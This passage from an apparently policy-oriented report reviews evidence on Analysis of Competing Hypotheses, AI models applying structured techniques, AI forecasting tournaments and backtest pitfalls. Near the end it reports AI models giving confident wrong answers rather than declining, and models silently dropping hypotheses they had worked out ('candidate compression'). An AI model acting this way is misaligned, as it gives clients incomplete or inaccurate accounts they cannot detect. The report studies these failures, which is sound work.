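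| Analyst | Score for A | Score for B | Preferred hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives −2 readily | −5 | −6 | A |
| In between | −5 | −5 | Neither |
| Gives −2 rarely | −5 | −3 | B |

The three analysts agree about the evidence but reach three different conclusions. Mandel and Tetlock conjectured that structured techniques add noise, and this is one way that could happen.

Members of the ACH group were more likely to list all the evidence, and 60% of them checked how far their conclusion depended on a few items, compared with 4% of the other group. A ministry that graded the two groups on their reasoning would probably have preferred the ACH group, even though its probabilities were no better.

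However, the other group's short instructions had prompted much of the same work as ACH, and 14 of its 25 analysts, without being asked to, drew a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the value of the extra rules that ACH adds, but it does little to test whether analysts should consider alternatives and weigh the evidence.

### What arithmetic could fix

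The researchers also tried adjusting the analysts' probabilities afterwards so that they added up to 1, while changing them as little as possible. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The total is 1.2, which is 0.2 too high, so the adjustment takes a quarter of the excess off each number:

$$\{0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.3\} \;\rightarrow\; \{0.15,\ 0.25,\ 0.35,\ 0.25\}$$

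(If this would push a number below zero, that number becomes zero and the others absorb the rest.)

To see why this helps, call the errors in the four probabilities $e_1$ to $e_4$ and their average $\bar e$. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum e_i^2 = \bar e^{\,2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum (e_i - \bar e)^2$$

The correct probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the same amount from each of the analyst's probabilities so that they also add up to 1 makes the errors add up to zero, so $\bar e$ is zero. This leaves the second part unchanged, so the average squared error can only fall or stay the same. The argument also works for Brier scores, because exactly one hypothesis turns out to be true and so the outcomes add up to 1.

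The experiment used average absolute error instead, and the adjustment cut it from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35%. Dividing each probability by the total did slightly better, at 0.13. The researchers then averaged the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts, which cut the error to 0.09, 61% below the original. Much of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

These improvements are less impressive than they sound. When the researchers processed random numbers the same way, averaging reduced the error by a similar amount. Averaging pulls scattered answers towards the middle, which here is 25% for each tribe, and the correct answers weren't far from that. Anyone can see this more clearly by scoring two simple rules against the correct probabilities.

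| Source of the four probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Analysts' original answers | 0.23 |
| Analysts' answers, adjusted to add up to 1 | 0.15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 0.135 |
| Each tribe's share of the population | 0.095 |
| Adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, averaged | 0.09 |

Someone who ignored all twelve facts and copied the population shares would have done about as well as the 50 analysts combined. Those shares wrongly rank Dengo ahead of Conda. The analysts did contribute something, though, because the ranking of the tribes improved as the researchers averaged more of their answers, and averaging random numbers did not improve it.

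Making probabilities add up requires no record of past forecasts and outcomes, whereas the correction for underconfidence that Mandel and Barnes used requires a long one. This makes it attractive for strategic questions, which may never resolve. For example, a ministry could ask an AI adviser, in separate conversations, for the probability that a waiting period will be obeyed, openly broken or quietly evaded. If these are the only possibilities and the answers add up to 1.5, the ministry knows immediately that at least one of them is wrong, although adjusting the total won't show which.

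### Whether ACH reduces bias

Heuer mainly wanted to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A technique that reduced it might be worth using even if one experiment found no gain in accuracy.

The best evidence that ACH does this comes from a small early study. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) asked 24 employees of a research company to investigate the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds, and after each round they said how confident they were in each of three possible causes. The researchers then checked whether people who favoured a cause went on to rate new evidence as more supportive of it.

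Among people who had never worked as analysts, the correlation between confidence and later ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH seemed to help beginners by weakening this correlation, which was already low among experienced analysts.

Even the result for beginners is weak. It comes from comparing seven people who used ACH with five who didn't, and the statistical test treated each person's nine answers as if they came from nine different people. The two groups also rated the evidence at different times, because the people without ACH did so at the end. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the study can't show whether less biased participants were closer to the truth.

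Later experiments were larger and mostly found no benefit. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, cite one by Martha Whitesmith, who used a case modelled on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons to test the version of ACH taught to Britain's agencies. ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In another experiment, described in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, 191 law students considered whether a suspect was guilty. With or without ACH, they looked mainly for evidence that might clear the suspect, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

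The ACH matrix may be the wrong way round. In a new experiment for the same paper, 161 university students and staff saw the evidence in an ACH matrix, which has the hypotheses across the top, in a matrix with the hypotheses down the side, or in ordinary text. Confirmation bias was significantly less common with the hypotheses down the side, while the ACH layout did no better than the text. This is probably because readers of the second matrix could take in everything about one hypothesis by reading along a row, whereas ACH makes them jump between hypotheses at every item of evidence. The change would be easy to make, but Heuer's common-sense reasoning did not lead him to it.

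The same paper also tested 62 Dutch military analysts and found that most of them showed no confirmation bias. If this is typical, agencies have been treating a problem that many of their staff don't have. A reader suggested in notes on Hypothesis (2024), a website for annotating documents, that today's analysts may be less biased because Heuer's ideas have spread through the profession. Experiments on current analysts can't rule this out. But it would support having taught analysts about bias, and wouldn't show that they need to fill in a matrix for each new question.

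### Are the experiments too artificial?

Defenders of ACH can say that an agency can learn very little about real analysis from a puzzle about imaginary tribes. Real analysts have to work with vague reports from sources who may be lying, rather than neat percentages, and they often don't know what all the hypotheses are.

Karvetski and Mandel designed their experiment with this objection in mind. They asked 227 Canadians with university degrees to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence used words such as "likely", and each informant had a reliability code like those intelligence agencies use. Before seeing the cases, participants said what probability each term and code meant to them. The researchers could then use each person's own numbers to work out what that person should conclude.

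For example, suppose that someone thinks "likely" means 75%, a poorly rated informant is right 55% of the time and a highly rated one is right 95% of the time. In one case, police think the suspect is likely to be a street artist. The poorly rated informant agrees, but the highly rated one says the suspect is in a gang. The odds in favour of a street artist are then

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.55}{0.45} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.19$$

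The probability that the suspect is a gang member is therefore about 84%. Participants tended to give answers closer to 50% than their own numbers implied, whether or not they used ACH. The ACH group did no better on any test of consistency. Its members also treated some evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as if it supported one of them.

This answers part of the objection, but evidence this vague left no correct answer, so the experiment measured whether people's judgments were coherent, not whether they were right. The participants also weren't analysts. According to the notes on Hypothesis, reviewers had found six experiments on ACH by 2024, and only about 70 of the nearly 700 participants worked in intelligence. Mandel helped run three of the six and write the review, which concluded that ACH had little or no overall benefit and advised agencies not to make it compulsory. An independent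 team that believed in the technique might have designed different tests.

Dhami and colleagues go further and argue that if ACH doesn't help with an easy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a harder one. That doesn't follow, because a written list of evidence may be very useful when there are hundreds of reports, even if it is of little use when everything fits on a page. The tribe experiment also gave people all four hypotheses, and everyone in the group without ACH considered all four. The experiment therefore couldn't test the most plausible benefit of Heuer's method, which is that it might make analysts think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed.

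There is little evidence either way on Heuer's belief that the techniques work best in groups. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of nine groups of three students that all used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every kind of group and was stronger where the members had started with similar beliefs. The study had no comparison groups using another method, so it can't show whether ACH reduced or increased the bias.

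One result suggests that ACH can make groups' averaged judgments less accurate. Karvetski and Mandel report that in an earlier experiment people judged the probabilities of several hypotheses before and after using ACH. The averages of their first answers were more accurate than the averages of their second, and the difference grew as more people were included. Averaging removes errors that vary from person to person, so ACH may have given people an error in common. One possible cause, found in the same experiment, is that people using ACH tended to count two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence in full, and did so more when the overlap was pointed out. ACH therefore seems to make it easier to mistake four reports from a single informant for four independent pieces of evidence.

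ACH may still help experienced teams with large, messy investigations. An agency that believes it does could test this, and has had decades to do so. Until one does, the complaint that the existing tests are unrealistic is only a reason to be unsure whether ACH works.

### Simpler techniques with better support

A psychologist's review of research on three structured techniques found no support for ACH but some for two older techniques, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to argue against the favoured view.

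Five people who brainstorm separately and then pool their lists usually produce more ideas, after duplicates are removed, than five people brainstorming together. The notes on Hypothesis list "brainstorming separately, then combining" among the methods likely to beat using no technique. An agency choosing by appearances would probably pick a meeting where everyone calls out ideas, because it looks more collaborative.

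These studies mostly measure how many ideas people produce, which doesn't show whether they can tell which idea is true. Brainstorming is best suited to the lowest degree of reliance, as a source of ideas. Devil's advocacy comes closer to improving the final judgment. The success of teams in the forecasting tournament is some indirect evidence for this, although team members shared news as well as criticism.

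These techniques all bring in something beyond one person's own thinking, whereas ACH mostly reorganises what an analyst already has. This difference might explain why the simpler methods do better, although the experiments were not designed to test that explanation.

### Giving the techniques to AI models

An AI adviser can follow an eight-step procedure without getting bored or skipping steps, so the failure of ACH among human analysts might not carry over to AI. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang et al., 2026) tested 15 language models with and without structured techniques. Its test, HypoArena, has 988 cases based on documents such as research papers, accident reports and company filings. An AI system removed the conclusions from each document and left the facts. The models had to propose hypotheses worth investigating and explain what supported them or how to check them.

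Each model handled the cases in two ways. In one, it answered straight away. In the other, it could choose from twelve techniques, including ACH and structured brainstorming, and apply them one after another. The techniques were adapted from a manual that Heuer co-wrote. A separate AI model then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because the order can affect an AI judge's choice. Zhong and colleagues converted the results into ratings like those used in chess.

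Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gained the most from the techniques, at 88 points. It had been the weakest of the 15 models, and its share of comparisons won rose from 12% to 21%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost nearly 60 points, and its share of wins fell from 72% to 57%. Overall, though, Zhong and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's original rating and its gain. More than half of the models moved by fewer than 10 points, and the average change was about zero.

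This average hides a pattern, however. Zhong and colleagues also give ratings for each field, and averaging the changes across the 15 models produces these figures:

| Field | Average change in rating | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | −34 | 2 of 15 |
| Machine learning | −17 | 5 of 15 |
| Social science | −25 | 4 of 15 |
| Financial analysis | +24 | 11 of 15 |
| IT operations | +13 | 10 of 15 |
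| Safety investigation | +38 | 12 of 15 |

The techniques tended to make answers worse in the three sciences and better in the other fields, which are closer to the work that Heuer had in mind. But in the sciences, each model also had to put forward a single main hypothesis, while in the other fields it could offer as many as it liked and the judge gave credit for covering distinct possibilities. The techniques may therefore have helped models produce a broader list without helping them choose from it. RAND's reviewers noticed something similar in intelligence reports. The techniques could therefore be more useful to a ministry that wants ideas about how companies might evade a rule than to one that wants to know which kind of evasion to expect.

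The judge compared answers on how well grounded, insightful and useful for an investigation they were, so none of these ratings measures accuracy. For comparison, Zhong and colleagues entered hypotheses drawn from the original documents, which reflect what the scientists or investigators had proposed or found. Three of the models ranked above these hypotheses when answering without techniques. A model can therefore win by suggesting a cause of an accident that looks better to the judge than the one investigators identified.

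Human experts also judged 1,500 of the comparisons, and their overall ranking of the models was almost the same as the AI judge's, although agreement was much weaker in biomedical science. This is some reason to take the judge's preferences seriously, but the experts were also judging how good the answers looked to a well-informed reader. The results also depend on the scoring method. The hypotheses from the original documents ranked first out of 31 entries when the AI judge graded each answer separately from 1 to 5, but eighth in direct comparisons among the same entries. If changing the scoring method can have that much effect, a gain or loss of 60 points is weak evidence about the quality of a model's advice.

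Some of the models' notes show a failure like the one in the tribe experiment, where human analysts judged the evidence well but failed to use those judgments in their probabilities. In several cases, especially with the techniques, a model worked out a wide range of plausible explanations but submitted only a few, which Zhong and colleagues call "candidate compression". In both cases the answer left out good analysis, and a client who received only the answer would not know. A ministry could ask an AI adviser for the hypotheses it dropped as well as the ones it kept, and have an official review both.

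Testing a technique is much cheaper with AI models than with people. The same model can answer every question both with and without the technique, and it won't remember its first answer. A ministry could therefore try ACH, devil's advocacy or a two-sentence instruction on questions whose outcomes it already knows but the model doesn't, and score the model's probabilities. The result might not hold for newer models. Kimi K2.6, the successor to the model that gained 88 points, gained only 9.

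## How good are AI systems' forecasting records?

Several organisations have scored AI forecasts since 2024, so a ministry that wants an adviser with a scored record can build on existing records. Two of these organisations, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, compare AI systems with some of the best human forecasters. In 2025 the humans were clearly ahead in both comparisons. By the summer of 2026 neither organisation could detect a difference in accuracy between the best AI systems and the humans.

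### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, also holds tournaments for bots, which are programs that use language models to research a question and submit a forecast. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picked for their past accuracy, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days per question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that time and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

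Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so it wasn't simply picking bots that had been lucky on the 99. It then combined each side's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and compared the two teams on each question with a head-to-head score:

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}\right)$$

Each probability is the one a team gave to the outcome that occurred, so a negative score means the bots did worse. Suppose the bots say 70% and the professionals say 80%. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. If it doesn't, the bots gave the actual outcome 30% and the professionals 20%, so the score is about +41. A team that is usually a little more confident in the right direction can therefore win most questions but lose much of its lead on a few. In early 2026 the professionals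 outscored the bots on 64% of the questions but finished only slightly ahead.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

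A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of 1%. The summer figure, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), covers questions from May to August. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The last interval in the table follows from that p-value.

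The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its wider interval makes it weaker evidence that the teams are equal. The professionals could still be several points better or worse. The table does establish that most of the 2025 gap is gone. The professionals may also have had some help from AI, since Metaculus noted in 2025 that they had AI tools to speed up their research.

The result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, about as badly as the top ten bots did in 2024. Individual professionals also did better than the team result suggests. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. A ministry that picks a bot without checking its results could easily get one much worse than a professional.

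### Winning an open contest

AI systems did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In September 2026 they took the top two places, as the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI system had won the Cup before.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his claim of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He did so a few weeks before the competition ended, when bots held first, fourth and fifth place. He now thinks that people often rely on judgment because proper analysis would take too long, and that AI systems can do the analysis. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the electoral board's documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. De Neufville works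 with the company that built this bot, so he has an interest in its reputation, but he compares such results to exhibition matches rather than stringent head-to-head contests.

Ranks in open contests call for caution because they depend heavily on who else enters and how much they take part. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. A company selling the bot would probably quote only the top 3% figure. Winning outright is more impressive, but when many bots compete, the winner has probably been lucky as well as good.

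### Parity with the superforecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems new questions in regular rounds. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions from sites where people bet on or forecast events. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of "superforecasters", the name Tetlock's team gave its most accurate volunteers.

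In October 2025 the best language model still trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems have since caught up. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

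The institute tested whether Cassi's system differed in accuracy from the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that accuracy is equal, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. The institute therefore says "likely" and warns that the margins of error overlap a great deal.

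Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers.

The complaint about forecasters working alone has good evidence behind it, since teams did better than individuals in Tetlock's tournament. The ForecastBench median combines the forecasts of 39 people, which captures some of the benefit of a team, but not what they would have learned from each other. So a ministry that hired a team of superforecasters might get better forecasts than the benchmark suggests.

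Good forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024 are still evidence of skill, but the AI systems have answered different questions, and questions vary in difficulty. For market questions, the Forecasting Research Institute corrects for this by subtracting the market's squared error from the forecaster's. The comparison is then fair only if beating the market is about as difficult now as it was in 2024. If prices have become more accurate, perhaps because people now trade with the help of AI, the comparison puts the AI systems at a disadvantage, and if prices have become less accurate, it favors them. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would remove the age gap, but Good Judgment wants a different design, with continuous updating and questions chosen by real decision-makers.

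Good Judgment also cited Metaculus, whose professionals had led the bots in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was fair for most results up to mid-2025, but Metaculus hadn't yet published the spring 2026 figures.

### Forecasting or copying the price

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price for each market question from ten days before their answers are due. A system could therefore do well by repeating the price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

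Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, asked how many forecasters had added anything to the market's information. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median appear to beat the market, by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively on the Brier scale, but Dominus calculates that about two entries would do so by chance.

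Dominus thinks these two deserve a closer look because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Without the correction, their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, than for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute named because it was already at the top of the table. Much of the data that made it stand out in July would still have been in the data Dominus tested in August.

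The test is also stricter than Dominus describes. He writes that forecasters failed to beat the price they were shown, but the scores he tested compare them with the price on the day their forecasts were due. That price reflected ten more days of news and was noticeably more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older price. On the public leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries score higher than copying the older price would, although some may have been lucky, and systems with internet access could have looked up the newer price.

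The two sides have tested different things, so both can be right. The Forecasting Research Institute's test can show that the best AI systems are hard to distinguish from superforecasters working alone, while Dominus's can show that most systems add nothing to a market price and that the evidence for the few exceptions is still weak. Dominus's test covers only questions that have a market price. The institute's overall comparison also includes the dataset questions, but those come from templates applied to regularly published records. Most of what a ministry would want to ask about a waiting period has neither a market price nor a data series behind it.

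ForecastBench's own trials give some idea of how much the price helps. It runs a set of basic models, without search tools, both with and without the price. Dominus reports the results on the benchmark's index, where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Someone who always says 50% | 50.0 |
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
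| Someone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The basic models did hardly better than someone who said 50% every time when they weren't given a market price. When they were given one, they would have done better to repeat it unchanged. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so nobody knows how well they or Cassi's system would have done without that information. The bots in the Metaculus tournaments show that systems with good research tools can do much better than these basic models, but Metaculus doesn't say how many of its questions also had a market price online.

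The index can mislead. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they hadn't made any new forecasts. It fell because the formula includes the market's average error over all questions so far, and newer questions had turned out harder for the market. A minister comparing the two scores might think that people were getting worse at forecasting.

The Financial Times compared forecasts by an AI system, the market and superforecasters of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices, while the superforecasters did better. In September 2025, for example, they were 100% sure of a cut when the market was in the low 90s. The cut came, but a correct forecast of 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score for that question by only 0.0064.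 The Federal Reserve decides on rates about eight times a year, so the test covers fewer than 20 decisions.

Trading profits would be more direct evidence that an AI system can beat a market. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting a founder whose AI system had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. That is almost 16 doublings, which is hard to do by luck alone. But this is one founder's account, and it comes from a conference where people whose systems had lost money would have had less reason to talk about them.

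### How backtests go wrong

In all these tournaments, a client has to wait for events to happen. Backtesting is much quicker because it scores a forecaster on past events whose outcomes the forecaster is not supposed to know. A ministry could test a new model on a thousand questions in an afternoon. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows several ways a model can obtain the answers or score well without forecasting.

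The most obvious reason a model might correctly predict a past event is that it has already read about it. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but they mean it as a guide for users, and the data may include some later information. Search tools can also leak information. Paleka and colleagues limited a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo to the months before October 2024, and still got a page that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize it won that October. Search results can hint at later events even when the pages themselves have the right date. A search for Wuhan limited to the time before the COVID-19 pandemic prominently returned the city's virology institute, because later interest in the institute affects how the search engine ranks results today.

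A model can also sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that it is in the test. Suppose people were asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and the question was later used in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known by 2025 only if she had already died. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of fault in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another. Backtests can avoid this by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

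The choice of questions can distort a backtest even when nothing leaks. Researchers often generate questions from old news reports, but newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so a model can guess from the question alone that a body was found. On the yes-or-no questions in that set, even crude programs that looked for such patterns were right more than 80% of the time. News reports also stop covering companies that have closed, so questions about what became of them are missing. A ministry that built a test from news about AI regulation would get plenty of questions about bills that passed but too few about bills that were dropped without much notice.

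A forecaster can also top a leaderboard by gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in 2023 with many questions about American politics in 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidential election. A forecaster who gives both candidates an even chance gets a mediocre score. Picking a winner and answering every question as if that result were certain gives a 50% chance of an excellent score. If several forecasters do this, one of them will probably come first. Asking many questions does little to prevent this, because one event decides most of the answers.

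### A leak in numbers

Leaked information can make a backtest overstate a model's accuracy even when it reveals only part of the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that a leak moves the forecast a model would have made without it a fraction $w$ of the way towards the true outcome. The remaining error is then $1-w$ times the original, and the squared error is $(1-w)^2$ times the original.

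Suppose a ministry tests an adviser on whether a foreign legislature passed an AI bill last year. The bill passed, to most people's surprise, and an honest forecast beforehand would have given it a 30% chance.

| How far the leak moves the forecast | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 30% | 0.490 | 0% |
| 30% of the way | 51% | 0.240 | 51% |
| Half of the way | 65% | 0.123 | 75% |
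| All the way | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A model that moved half of the way would forecast 65%, which looks sensible and wouldn't make anyone suspect a leak, yet removes three-quarters of the squared error. If the bill had been expected to pass and the forecast without a leak had been 90%, the squared error would have been only 0.01, and even a complete leak could hardly have improved the score. Leaks therefore inflate scores most on surprising events, which are the ones a ministry most wants an adviser to foresee.

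Zhang and Stadie show that the usual test for leaks doesn't work. The test compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, and testers suspect that the model remembered the answers if it did much better on the earlier events. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models ForecastBench questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's knowledge is more current just after its training ends than a year later, and this legitimate advantage affects scores in the same way as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of extra data from the same kind of backtest can separate the two.

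They suggest using outside information to check whether a model had already seen the answers. One method is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the model's training cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should go out of date gradually, whereas memorised answers stop abruptly. Another is to compare the model with an older one that can't have seen any of the answers. Suppose the newer model's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.10 on events before its cutoff and 0.16 on events after it, while the older model scores 0.18 and 0.20 on the same events. The older model's rise of 0.02 can't come from leaks, so it measures how much harder the later questions were. The other 0.04 of the newer model's rise is probably due to leakage, without which it would have scored 0.14 on the earlier events.

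This method assumes that both models' knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. If the older model is so weak that recent knowledge hardly helps it, the method will overestimate how much of the difference comes from leaks. But when Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked answers to one of two otherwise identical models, their methods detected the leak and found none in the other model. Among leading models, one showed a clear sign of a leak at the cutoff date. Five others that had looked suspicious on the usual check showed no significant leak at the dates tested. A ministry should ask the developer for a similar correction and the assumption behind it, rather than dismiss a good backtest because leaks are possible.

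Neither method deals with leaks through search. To prevent these, Paleka and colleagues suggest saving snapshots of reliable web pages at different times and letting the model search only the snapshot from the right period. This keeps out later pages, but the search program would also have to be old or very simple, so that it didn't rank pages by what became important later.

### Whose record is it?

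Even if an excellent record comes from live tournaments with no leaked answers, a client still has to ask whether the system now on offer made those forecasts.

Metaculus runs its own forecasting bots, each with a different language model, and keeps their instructions nearly the same from season to season. Its bot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024. Metaculus reports that it came 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 in the next three quarters. The bot hardly changed apart from its news source and small revisions to its model and instructions, while its rivals had newer models. Anyone who chose it for its first result would have had one of the lowest-ranked bots within a year.

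Upgrading to a new model is usually right, but the forecasting record then belongs to its predecessor. The new model may not forecast better, either. In the spring 2026 tournament, the Metaculus bot with GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher than the one with GPT-5.2, and the much older o3 was close behind both, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Results also arrive late. Wilson (2026) published the spring results in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* on 2 September, almost eight months after the tournament opened, and by November OpenAI was offering a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

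The same model can perform very differently with different settings. When Metaculus raised GPT-5.1's reasoning effort setting, the model's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, on a scale where zero is the average for the bots in the comparison. All eight models tested this way scored higher with more reasoning effort. A company could honestly advertise the higher score and then sell a cheaper service that runs on the lower setting.

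The software around the model also makes a difference. The winning bot in the spring ran several research programs at once, took screenshots of the web pages that would settle a question, and combined the results of repeated runs. The best bot with a single set of instructions came 18th of 173, whereas in earlier seasons the best such bot had usually finished in the top ten. An official who types a question about waiting periods into an ordinary chatbot may be using the same language model as a winning bot, but without most of the software that helped it win.

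A ministry can partly deal with this by keeping a private list of unresolved questions and giving them to both the old and new versions before it switches. If the two versions give similar answers, the old one's record gives some indication of how the new one will perform. If they often disagree, the ministry can wait for the questions they disagree on to resolve before relying on the new version for similar ones.

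### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A forecasting score also doesn't measure how an adviser behaves when it doesn't know a fact. In a tournament, a forecaster who knows nothing about a question can say 50%, and the scoring rule rewards this honesty. But a briefing on AI policy contains dozens of statements about what a law requires or how much computing power a company has, usually without probabilities.

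Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In the firm's figures from autumn 2026, given in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at their highest effort setting. It was 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

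For example, suppose that two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 400, or 236 questions, and declines to answer the rest. The second gives wrong answers to only 4%, or 16 questions. About 28% of the answers the first model gives are wrong, compared with under 3% for the second, yet both would have the same score on a test that counted only correct answers.

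A low guessing rate isn't enough, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. Search tools should reduce guessing, since a model that can look up a law has less need to guess what the law requires. But a ministry choosing between two systems with similar forecasting scores would have good reason to prefer the one that guesses less, especially if nobody has time to check every statement in the briefings.

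### Questions about AI itself

The tournaments include questions about AI. In the spring, for instance, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March, and whether Anthropic would be an officially designated supply-chain risk on 1 May, which it was. But Metaculus breaks down its results by the form of the question, not by subject, so nobody can tell from them how the bots did on AI. Across all subjects, the bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions and slightly better on questions with a numerical answer.

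A separate score for AI questions would mean little because there are so few of them. The 99 questions that both teams answered covered 17 subject areas, or about six per area if evenly spread. If scores on AI questions varied as much as the spring scores did overall, an average over six questions would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The bots could trail on AI questions by as much as they trailed overall in 2025, and six questions would be too few to show it.

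Metaculus often shares its data with researchers, so someone could collect the AI questions from every season and score them together. That would give perhaps a few dozen questions, mostly about company announcements and government decisions a few months ahead. It would also mix forecasts from 2024 bots with those from much better 2026 bots. A ministry would learn more by writing a hundred new questions about AI and giving them to both its own officials and the AI systems it is considering.

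## Does forecasting skill carry over to strategic advice?

Suppose the ministry has put its hundred questions about AI to several systems, and one has clearly forecast the answers best. The ministry now asks that system whether to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Part of the advice will be forecasts like those the system has just made well. The rest will be judgments that no tournament has scored, and the ministry has to decide how much it can infer about their quality from the system's forecasting score.

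### What the ministry can score, and when

| Part of the advice | Example | When a score is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | How long a wait does Anthropic already impose on itself? | Now |
| Short-range forecasts | Will Anthropic start training its next model by the end of January 2027? | Within months |
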